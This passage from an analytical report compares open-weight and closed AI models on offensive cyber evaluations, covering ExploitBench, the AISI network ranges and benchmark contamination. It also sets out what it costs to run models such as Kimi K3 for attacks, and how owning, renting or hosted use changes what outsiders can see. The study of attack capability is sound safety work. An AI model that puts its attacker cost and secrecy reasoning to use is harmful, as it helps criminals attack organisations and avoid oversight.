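The lags in months in the CAISI rows and the last row are differences between release dates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a general lag of four to eight months, based on outside data. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

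Epoch AI's estimates of the general lag are the shortest, which may be partly due to how it matches models. In the scores it published with its May estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.5. By the earliest-match rule, K2.6 lagged by at least five months. Kimi K2.5, released in January, lagged by at least five and a half, because GPT-5, released the previous August, scored higher. Epoch presumably matches models in some other way or has recalculated the scores since. The earliest-match rule puts its general lag much closer to CAISI's six months.

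The rise from three months to four is also weak evidence that the general gap widened. Epoch reported average gaps of about 7 ECI points in October and 8 in May, but the size of a point changed between the two reports. For example, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in the October data and less than 3 in the May data.

Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further behind on hacking than on general work. This may be because closed services block the outputs a developer would need to copy their models' hacking skills, which is how The Decoder explains K3's weak exploits. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lags by about four months on cyber tasks and about six months on general work. The pattern probably varies between models, since Z.ai and Moonshot have given different amounts of attention to security tasks.

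Sudden jumps at the frontier may explain the rest of the disagreement about cyber. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In June, GLM-5.2 roughly matched February's closed models on short tasks, a lag of four months. GLM-5.3 could improve a great deal by August and still fall short of the two April models, so its closest match would still be a model from around February, a lag of six months or more. K3.1 Pro reached the level of the April models in the autumn, and the lag fell back to about five months.

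This account assumes that Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, which is the more usual method. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Counting back from 23 October instead gives March or April, which would put GLM-5.3 much closer to the April jump.

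There is moderately good evidence that the cyber gap narrowed after 2025. AISI measured both periods itself. However, the earlier range covers models released over nine months, the later one depends mainly on GLM-5.2, and the two ranges overlap between six and seven months. AISI's December finding that the gap "has broadly held" does not suggest that it is still shrinking. A lag of roughly four to eight months fits nearly all the 2026 figures.

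### Contaminated tests

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a solution to a problem it could not otherwise solve. Contamination makes the measured lag shorter if it raises the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed models.

SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to this problem because its 489 faults come from 12 public software projects, and anyone can read the fixes online. Some of those fixes could be among the millions of code changes in GLM-5's training data. Z.ai may have filtered them out, and CAISI does not accuse it of training on the test.

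CAISI avoids the problem by using PortBench, a benchmark it has not published. Models must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on this benchmark. Z.ai, using standard coding benchmarks, had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Compared only with Anthropic's models, Z.ai's ranking implies that GLM-5.2 lags by at most two months, since Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, while CAISI's result implies a lag of more than four months.

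The next table shows CAISI's scores and each closed model's lead, converted to points on CAISI's ability scale. The conversion is approximate because it treats a whole benchmark as one task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | Lead over GLM-5.2 | PortBench (private) | Lead over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | — | 41.7% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 140 points | 60.7% | 130 points |
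| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 60 points | 78.0% | 280 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 180 points | 80.1% | 300 points |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had much larger leads on the private test than on the public one. Contamination would have this effect. Opus 4.8's lead was about the same on both tests, but contamination could still explain all three results if Opus 4.8 had also seen some of the public answers. Another possible explanation is that rewriting a whole program is a different job from fixing one fault, and GPT-5.5 may be better at it. PortBench is a good reason to distrust Z.ai's ranking, but it does not prove that GLM-5.2 memorised answers.

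The hacking benchmarks behind CAISI's cyber estimate are public too. ExploitBench uses vulnerabilities discovered since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. CTF-Archive takes 285 challenges from a public training site. If open-weight models were trained on more of the solutions than closed models were, GLM-5.2's true cyber lag would be longer than four months. But AISI's narrow tasks also showed a four-month lag, so contamination of CAISI's tests alone could not explain the result.

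Some public tests have also become too easy. On one set of mathematics problems, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. When both models solve nearly every problem, their scores can be close even if their abilities differ greatly, and the open-weight model will seem to have caught up.

### Effort and error

A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluators try to get good work from it. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, although the prompt only tells the model how to lay out its answer. Such a drop matters a lot near the top of the scale, where a fall from 95.5% to 90.5% equals about 140 points by the same rough conversion, as much as Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

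AISI did not look for special prompts or other ways to improve the open-weight models' results, so it says it probably underestimated their performance slightly. This underestimate could grow over time, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep improving the harness or training the model further. If it does, the gap will be narrower a few months after release than on release day, as attackers may have had time to adapt the model. Customers of a closed model can also improve their harnesses, but they usually have less freedom to retrain the model.

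CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is the right comparison for estimating how far Z.ai lags in underlying capability, but it is less suited to estimating what an attacker gains, because ordinary customers do not get those versions. An open-weight model several months behind can still help an attacker more than the public version of a stronger closed model.

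Even a careful test leaves some uncertainty about a model's score, and how many months of lag that uncertainty represents depends on the speed of progress. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months apart and differ by 8.2 ECI points, so OpenAI gained about one point a month. At that rate, a three-point error in an open-weight model's score changes its estimated lag by about three months.

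Epoch's confidence intervals for individual models overstate the uncertainty about the gaps between them. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes both GPT-5's score of 150.0 and GPT-5.5's 158.2, so on that basis alone K2.6 could have been more than eight months behind or not behind at all. But the intervals for all three models extend about three points down and eight points up, so much of the uncertainty probably comes from the scale itself and cancels out when Epoch subtracts one score from another. Tech Jack Solutions gives Epoch's 90% interval for the average gap as 7 to 11 points. At one point a month, the ends of that interval are about four months apart.

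A small change in score can also produce a different match. K2.6 lagged by at least five months when matched with Gemini 3 Pro. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have been matched with GPT-5 and the lag would have been more than eight months. AISI and CAISI avoid some of this by looking for models with similar scores, but then they have to judge how close the scores must be.

### Models without a match

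Release dates leave out models that developers have not released. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch warned that unpublished closed models may make the real lag longer than four months. AISI uses Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June 2026 but notes that it is not Anthropic's most capable model. Open-weight developers also train and test their models before release, so counting from pre-release dates for both open and closed models would not necessarily lengthen the lag by much. Outside defenders also gain no time to prepare from an unreleased model unless the company shares the model or what it finds.

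A more serious bias is that researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. The lag is still unknown for closed models that no open-weight model has matched, and those may be the hardest to match. For example, Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range, but K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did not.

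The best closed models have also improved quickly since Epoch's May estimate. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the ECI in October. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174 in November, more than the earlier trend predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That eight-point gain is as large as the average gap between open and closed models in May, although Epoch may have changed the scale between May and November. If Moonshot and Z.ai continue to improve at their old pace, they will need longer to match Fable 5.2 than past lags suggest.

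### The forecast for 2027

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it likely that open-weight models will reach today's closed frontier in 2027. AISI cited this forecast in December, according to Martin. Adding AISI's lag estimate of four to seven months to early December gives a date between April and July 2027. Even a ten-month lag, the top of AISI's 2025 range, would give a date in October, so the forecast allows for much slower progress than in 2026.

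The main reason to doubt the forecast is the size of the latest jump, described in the title of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A similar doubt arose in July, when AISI said its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro did so within months, matching the newer Mythos 5. This supports the forecast, but it is only one case, and open models will catch up again only if a developer that reaches the new level publishes its weights.

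## What open models achieve in simulated attacks

Some hacking tests give a model a single flaw in a program and measure how much control over the program it can gain. Others place it in a simulated company network and measure how far it gets through an attack. In July 2026, the best open-weight models were well behind the leading closed models on both kinds of test. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on new network simulations, but OpenAI's latest models could do considerably more.

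### Exploits in Chrome's V8 engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, with all of V8's usual defences left on. The model gets the source code, copies of the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has 300 turns, each a round of thinking and a tool call. Because it has the patch, the model does not need to find the flaw, much like an attacker who studies a new security update to attack people who have not installed it.

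The benchmark grades 16 outcomes in five tiers. The table shows for how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier in May 2026, combining the results of three runs per flaw. GLM-5.1 was the predecessor of GLM-5.2, and Kimi K2.6 was the predecessor of K3.

| Tier | Outcomes in tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
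| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Gain partial control inside V8's internal barrier | 4 | 35 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Reach memory outside the barrier | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Take over what the program runs | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on all 18 flaws in the last row. The two Chinese models nearly always reached the flawed code, which mostly requires reading the patch, but they triggered fewer than half of the flaws and gained almost no control.

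The grading program changes secret values and the layout of memory between rounds, and a model gets credit only if its exploit works in all three rounds. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit. The changes between rounds make it hard to score by copying details from a published exploit, although a model can still use general methods it learned in training.

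In a joint assessment that AISI and CAISI published in July, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 on none. The agencies did not name the American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

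The score is the share of available outcomes that a model achieves. If all 16 outcomes count for every flaw, a model that triggered all 41 flaws in every graded way but got no further would score 31%, about the same as K3. The leaders' 20 successes at arbitrary code execution account for only about 3 of their 76 points. The number of tasks that end in code execution is therefore more useful for judging danger than the overall score.

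These results predate GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though different testers produced the two figures.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

Two weeks before the joint assessment, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. The joint score of 24% is higher by about 17 of 656 possible outcomes, and the agencies have not published a reason for the difference. If CAISI's margin is a standard error and the joint score has a similar one, the two scores are about two standard errors apart, so chance could explain much or all of the gap.

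The test setup may also have changed. CAISI rewrote the benchmark for its own testing software and turned on automatic nudges (messages urging the model to keep going or submit its work). If the joint assessment left the nudges out, GLM-5.2 would probably have scored lower, because they slightly helped GLM-5.1 in Lee and Brumley's tests. A change in scoring is a more plausible explanation, since combining the best results from several runs gives a higher figure than averaging them. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.2 was 24.4%, which supports the higher figure but does not explain the lower one. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by about 8 points on the higher figure and 11 on the lower.

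### How harnesses change scores

Lee and Brumley ran each model in a plain harness and in one that added prompts during the run. The second harness sent a reminder after 50 turns without a submission for grading. It also told the model to focus on the best result still within reach once three-quarters of the budget was spent, and asked the model to continue if it stopped early.

| Model | Partial control, plain harness | Partial control, with nudges |
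|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 flaws | 37 flaws |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

The same messages helped GPT-5.5 a lot and apparently halved the result of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But connection failures ended roughly three times as many of Gemini's runs early when it received the messages, so the messages may have had little to do with its lower result. For Mythos Preview, the messages slightly increased the number of flaws that gave it partial control but cut its cases of arbitrary code execution from 18 to 16.

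GPT-5.5 also ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. There it gained partial control on 20 flaws and achieved arbitrary code execution on one, which it had not done in either of the other harnesses. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws in the plain harness, so most of the difference between the two models came from the models themselves. Codex also cut GPT-5.5's cost per run by about four-fifths.

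Changing the harness affected some of these scores more than the coding scores of GLM-5.2 and K3, which hardly changed between Claude Code and other harnesses. This may be partly because exploit work involves long stretches without visible progress, when a model can easily stop early or fail to submit a partial result. Anthropic now runs its models on ExploitBench both with and without nudges and sends the transcripts to the benchmark's creators to check.

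Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fairer but may not show each model's best performance, whereas an attacker can tailor the harness to one model.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The network has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

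The model starts with access to the network and calls tools in a simple loop. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a run can use up to 100 million tokens, and the harness compresses older parts of the transcript as the transcript grows.

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, and the two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 runs.

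The open-weight models did worse than the leading American models in the joint assessment. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished once in ten runs, so its other nine runs ended at about step 15 on average. If the leaders' average comes from the models with 6 and 7 finishes, their unfinished runs ended at about step 22 on average, so they also got further when they failed.

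UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its single success shows that such an attack is possible, though a user could not count on it succeeding in any particular run.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in AISI's comparison. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

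### Short tasks, scenarios and real targets

The security company Irregular has three separate test suites, which cover short technical tasks, attacks with several stages, and open-ended research on real targets. Testing short tasks separately from long attacks helps to explain why GLM-5.2 stalled. The results below come from Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

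| Suite | Type of work | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Tasks | short technical tasks | solved three | solved several |
| CyScenarioBench | attacks with several stages | solved none | first verified solve by an open-weight model in Irregular's tests |
| FrontierCyber | research on real targets | solved none | solved none |

On short tasks, GLM-5.2 showed technical skill comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On CyScenarioBench, it often completed the first stage of an attack but failed to build on it, while the three closed models did better. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was sustaining a long chain of dependent steps.

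AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind on long ones. Two evaluators using different tasks found this weakness, which is fairly good evidence that GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones because it could not keep a long attack going. It may also have lacked a particular skill that step 12 required.

Irregular found that, over long sessions, K3 was more consistent than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of what it had already achieved, reading the output of its tools correctly, and recovering from failed approaches. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began solving its challenges in early 2026, and K3 began solving them a few months later.

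Irregular suggests that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks. A first solve is weak evidence for this, because a model can solve one challenge and still be far behind on the rest of the suite. Irregular does not give the number of challenges or attempts, so readers cannot calculate success rates from its results.

Some of the short Atomic Tasks that K3 solved involved exploiting a browser, but it failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. K3 did especially well at adapting publicly known methods to a limited setting. V8 with all its defences on is a harder target, and exploiting it often requires a new chain of steps for each flaw.

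K3 made progress in its research on FrontierCyber but never demonstrated an effect on a target's security. This fits Moonshot's own tests, in which K3 found real flaws but often failed to produce a working exploit.

### Networks with stronger defences

By autumn the best models could finish The Last Ones so often that it no longer separated them well, so AISI built harder ranges. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines sign their network traffic so that others can detect tampering. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), the model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps.

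Martin reports that K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 finished 2. On average, they reached steps 20 and 19, respectively. Both models could therefore sometimes complete an attack on a network with working antivirus software, a clear advance on what K3 showed in July.

In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no login details. The machines have up-to-date patches and user accounts have fewer privileges, but AISI left one vulnerable website exposed as a way in. K3.1 Pro finished once in ten runs. Mythos 5 never finished, though its best run reached step 21.

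AISI ran both models in the same harness, without internet access, and allowed up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit on The Last Ones. It turned off Mythos 5's safeguards but used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot served it, so the results compare the two models' abilities.

Neither model finished Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in 12 attempts. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI planted no route for the model to find, and the security review found no known way to break in.

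OpenAI's newest models broke in on every run they completed, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had turned off the safeguards of all three. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which isn't comparable to the five months AISI spent building the range, though some reports compare the two.

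Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones did not work. AISI had not seen this behavior on its ranges before. It may be the most important difference from K3.1 Pro, which had finished only ranges with a planted route.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup mistake gave the OpenAI models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. This put them in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. If K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 ran on the same version of the test, they failed despite this advantage.

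### How much ten runs can show

Ten pass-or-fail runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed. The table shows the true success rates compatible with each result, using exact 95% confidence intervals that treat the runs as independent.

| Model and range | Finished runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| K3.1 Pro, Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
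| Mythos 5, Doing Life | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| K3.1 Pro, Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos 5, Doing Life Advanced | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| K3.1 Pro, Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The result of 3 against 2 on Doing Life is no evidence that K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40% and K3.1 Pro's were 20%, K3.1 Pro would still finish more runs in about one in ten comparisons of ten runs each. AISI would need around 300 runs of each model to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence. K3.1 Pro's single success on the advanced version is equally weak evidence that it is better.

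The average number of steps also reflects unfinished runs, so the averages of 20 and 19 on Doing Life are better evidence than the number of finishes for AISI's judgement that the models are comparable. But the averages don't rule out a modest difference, and the steps are not equally hard.

The larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-6.2 Astra and K3.1 Pro were equally good at Zero Energy, the chance that all 12 successes would be GPT-6.2 Astra's and all 12 failures K3.1 Pro's would be about one in 2.7 million. K3's single finish on The Last Ones is also well below the combined 13 in 20 of the two most reliable closed models. If all three were equally reliable, the chance of K3 falling at least this far behind would be less than 1%.

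A model with a low success rate can still do harm. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker with many possible targets might accept those odds. Against a single real organisation, though, later attempts would probably be harder, because a failed attempt might alert its staff.

### What the simulations leave out

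None of the ranges has a security team that watches for intruders and responds, for example by disconnecting a machine or locking an account. Doing Life and Zero Energy have automatic protections, but The Last Ones has no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A model can therefore try one approach after another without consequences. The results do not show whether it could stay hidden, which might require very different behavior from what earns a good score.

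The tests also mostly leave out the step of gaining initial access. In The Last Ones and Doing Life, the model starts inside the network. The advanced version of Doing Life requires it to break in, but through a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. K3.1 Pro has therefore shown that it can sometimes get in through a weak point and finish an attack, but not that it can break into a well-secured network from outside. This limit matters less if a criminal already has access and wants a model to do the rest.

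The ranges are also smaller than most company networks and have no cloud services or employees. A small network is easier to explore but offers fewer ways in. Real employees make mistakes that an attacker can use, but they may also notice that something is wrong. It is hard to say whether these differences make the ranges easier or harder to attack than real networks.

ExploitBench supplies both the flaw and the patch, so it does not measure the ability to discover a flaw. A high score also does not mean that an exploit would work reliably on an unknown version of Chrome or get past security software. Chrome runs web pages in restricted processes, so even a complete exploit of V8 does not normally give an attacker control of the whole computer.

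In other respects, the tests may understate the danger. They measure what a model does without help, but a skilled person could take over when it stalls and then hand the task back. GLM-5.2's quick start on The Last Ones could be useful to someone who knows how to get past step 11. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because success in one environment does not show the most a model can do.

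AISI plans to test models on the next version of Zero Energy both from outside the network and from an existing foothold. This would measure separately how well they break in and how well they move around once inside, which the current results cannot distinguish.

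## Who can run these models, and at what cost

Anyone with a 2-terabyte drive and a one-gigabit internet connection can download Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours. Running it at a useful speed takes a server with eight of the newest AI chips, or several older servers. Few individuals own such machines, but renting them for an afternoon costs a few hundred dollars, and running a single simulated attack through a hosting company costs tens of dollars.

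### How much memory the weights need

A language model runs fast only if its weights fit in the memory attached to the chips. Their size in bytes is:

`memory = parameters × bits per parameter / 8`

Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the K3 download at 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB). That is about 4.5 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, although Moonshot uses a 4-bit format, MXFP4. In MXFP4, each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. The rest of the difference probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. If those parts use 16 bits, they make up about 2% of the parameters.

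Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so holding K3's weights takes twelve chips. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so the 8-bit version on Z.ai's *GLM-5.2-FP8* page takes about 753 GB, or six chips. Z.ai's original release uses 16 bits per parameter, according to SemiAnalysis. That doubles the size to about 1,507 GB, nearly as much as K3, which has almost four times as many parameters.

These chips usually come in servers of eight. The table shows how much memory common configurations have left after loading each model. The prices are mostly from November 2026 and come from Spheron, another chip-rental company. "Spot" chips are cheaper, but the provider can take them back at short notice.

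| Chips | Total memory | Left with K3 | Left with GLM-5.2 (8-bit) | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | does not fit | 375 GB | $27 spot, $44 on demand |
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | 25 GB short | 783 GB | — |
| 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | 695 GB | 1,503 GB | $54 spot, $88 on demand |
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB | 1,551 GB | $54 spot |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | 999 GB | 1,807 GB | $64 (Hyperstack), $70 spot (Spheron) |

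K3 is easiest to run on eight B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a popular free program for running language models. On those machines it takes little more than one command. The older H100 is not on the official hardware list, but Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 H100s. Three H100 servers, with 24 chips in total, would have had enough memory for the weights. Hyperstack probably used four because K3's 896 experts divide evenly among 32 chips but not among 24.

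### Memory for long tasks

A model also needs memory for the transcript it is working on. According to SemiAnalysis' figures, GLM-5.2 has 78 layers and stores 576 numbers per layer for every token. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, this comes to:

`78 × 576 × 2 bytes ≈ 90 kilobytes per token`

A million-token transcript therefore takes about 90 GB. Six H200 chips have only 93 GB left after loading the weights, so one such transcript leaves almost no memory for the rest of the software. Eight chips have room for about four such transcripts. K3 is a much larger model, but it uses a fixed-size memory that keeps the same transcript to about 28 GB.

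Spheron calculates that K3 leaves 743 GB free on eight B300 chips, enough for 26 transcripts of a million tokens each, while vLLM writes that the model "can barely fit". Much of the difference may come from how the chips share the work. In the arrangement that answers a single user fastest, each chip may have to keep its own copy of the data stored for each transcript. Each chip has about 93 GB free, so the server could then hold only three full-length transcripts, which is plenty for one attacker but too few for a company with thousands of customers.

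### Owning, renting and hosting

Running a model on one's own machines reveals the least to outsiders, although the chip seller may know who bought the hardware and the target of an attack may notice the traffic. It is also the largest commitment. Even renting eight B300 chips continuously for a year would cost about $472,000 at Spheron's spot price.

Renting chips by the hour removes most of that commitment but involves a cloud company. The company knows the customer's account and payment details, how many chips they use, and for how long. It can usually also see where their network traffic goes. The customer controls the software, so the company does not normally see the prompts or know which model is running. It can shut the machines down, but it first needs a reason to suspect misuse, such as a complaint from a victim.

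A hosting company receives every prompt and returns every tool call, so it can scan them for signs of an attack and close accounts it suspects. But a customer banned by one host can try another, or rent chips and run the model without a host.

For a small number of tasks, a hosted service is by far the cheapest option because many customers share each server. AISI's successful attacks with K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each through a hosted service. The same money would rent a server with eight B300 chips for 47 minutes. If an attack took ten hours, renting that server would cost $539, and the attacker would have to run about 13 attacks at once to match the hosted price. Attackers with only a few targets therefore have a financial reason to use a hosted service, the option that lets an outsider see the most of their activity. Attackers who have many targets or strongly need secrecy have more reason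 to rent or buy servers.

### Smaller and compressed versions

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so the weights are rounded more coarsely. According to Spheron, K3's predecessor Kimi K2.6 takes about 1 terabyte at 8 bits and 630 GB at 4 bits. This reduces the hardware from eight H200 chips to four of the newer B200s. GLM-5.2 would shrink to about 377 GB at 4 bits, small enough for three H200 chips.

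The same step saves almost nothing for K3, which is already a 4-bit model. Moonshot AI applied the rounding during the later stages of training, so the model could learn to compensate for it. Someone who compresses a finished model usually skips that training and risks losing more quality. Rounding K3 to 2 bits would shrink it to about 700 GB, which fits on one server of eight H200 chips, but each weight could then take only four values before scaling.

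Compressing a model can make it slightly less reliable, which hardly shows on short tasks but can matter a lot in a long attack. Suppose a model makes a fatal error on 0.1% of steps and compression doubles that to 0.2%. Its chance of finishing a ten-step task falls from 99% to 98%, but for a 300-step task it falls from 74% to 55%. A compressed model's scores on short questions are therefore a poor guide to its hacking ability.

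People who can accept slower output can also run these models without expensive chips. KTransformers, which SemiAnalysis lists among the programs that can run GLM-5.2, can keep much of a model in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but slower. At 8 bits, GLM-5.2 has to read about 40 GB of weights for each token it writes. Memory that delivers 400 GB a second would therefore allow at most ten tokens a second, and at that rate a million tokens would take about 28 hours. Some developers have also run K3 on clusters of consumer graphics cards, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The weights alone would fill 49 cards with 32 GB of memory each.

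Smaller models avoid the problem but are less capable. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch based this on measures such as science questions, general knowledge and users' preferences, none of which tests a long attack. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further behind closed models on AISI's cyber ranges than on its short tasks. Models that fit on a home computer may therefore well take more than a year to match today's best models at autonomous hacking.

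### What an attack costs

In July, AISI compared the cost of open-weight models with that of the closed models they roughly matched on short tasks.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
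| Short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. The short-task figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which are presumably the easier ones. The range figures are the price of the tokens used, regardless of how far the model got. DeepSeek's $1.19 attack, for example, was much less successful than Opus 4.5's $85 attack.

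For an attacker, the more useful figure is the expected cost of one success:

`cost per success = cost per run / success rate`

A $10 run that works 25% of the time costs $40 per success, because it takes four attempts on average, while a $2 run that works 2% of the time costs $100 per success. These figures assume that attempts are independent. If a model always gets stuck at the same step, repeating the run will never produce a success.

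The $42 for K3.1 Pro is probably not a cost per success in this sense. Faisal describes it as the spending on each successful run, which suggests it leaves out the failed ones. If failed runs also cost $42, K3.1 Pro's three successes in ten runs on Doing Life cost about $140 each, and its single success on the advanced version cost $420. Failed runs may cost more, since a model that never finishes can keep going until it reaches its limit of 200 million tokens. If they cost twice as much as successful runs, the figures rise to $238 and $798.

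The Doing Life result is compatible with success rates from 7% to 65%, so even if every run cost $42, each success could cost anywhere from $65 to $600. All of these sums are small for a criminal group. But they do not show that K3.1 Pro is cheaper to attack with than Mythos 5, the closed model it matched, because, as Martin notes, AISI gave no comparable figure for that model.

Spending more per run can also raise the success rate. In a study of seven models released up to February 2026, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its ranges by up to 59%, and saw no plateau. The operator needed no particular skill for this. The gains were roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes about ten times as many tokens as the last.

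### How fast costs are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or about 3.6-fold every six months. If the same trend applied to K3.1 Pro's successful runs, the $42 would fall to about $12 in six months and $3 in a year.

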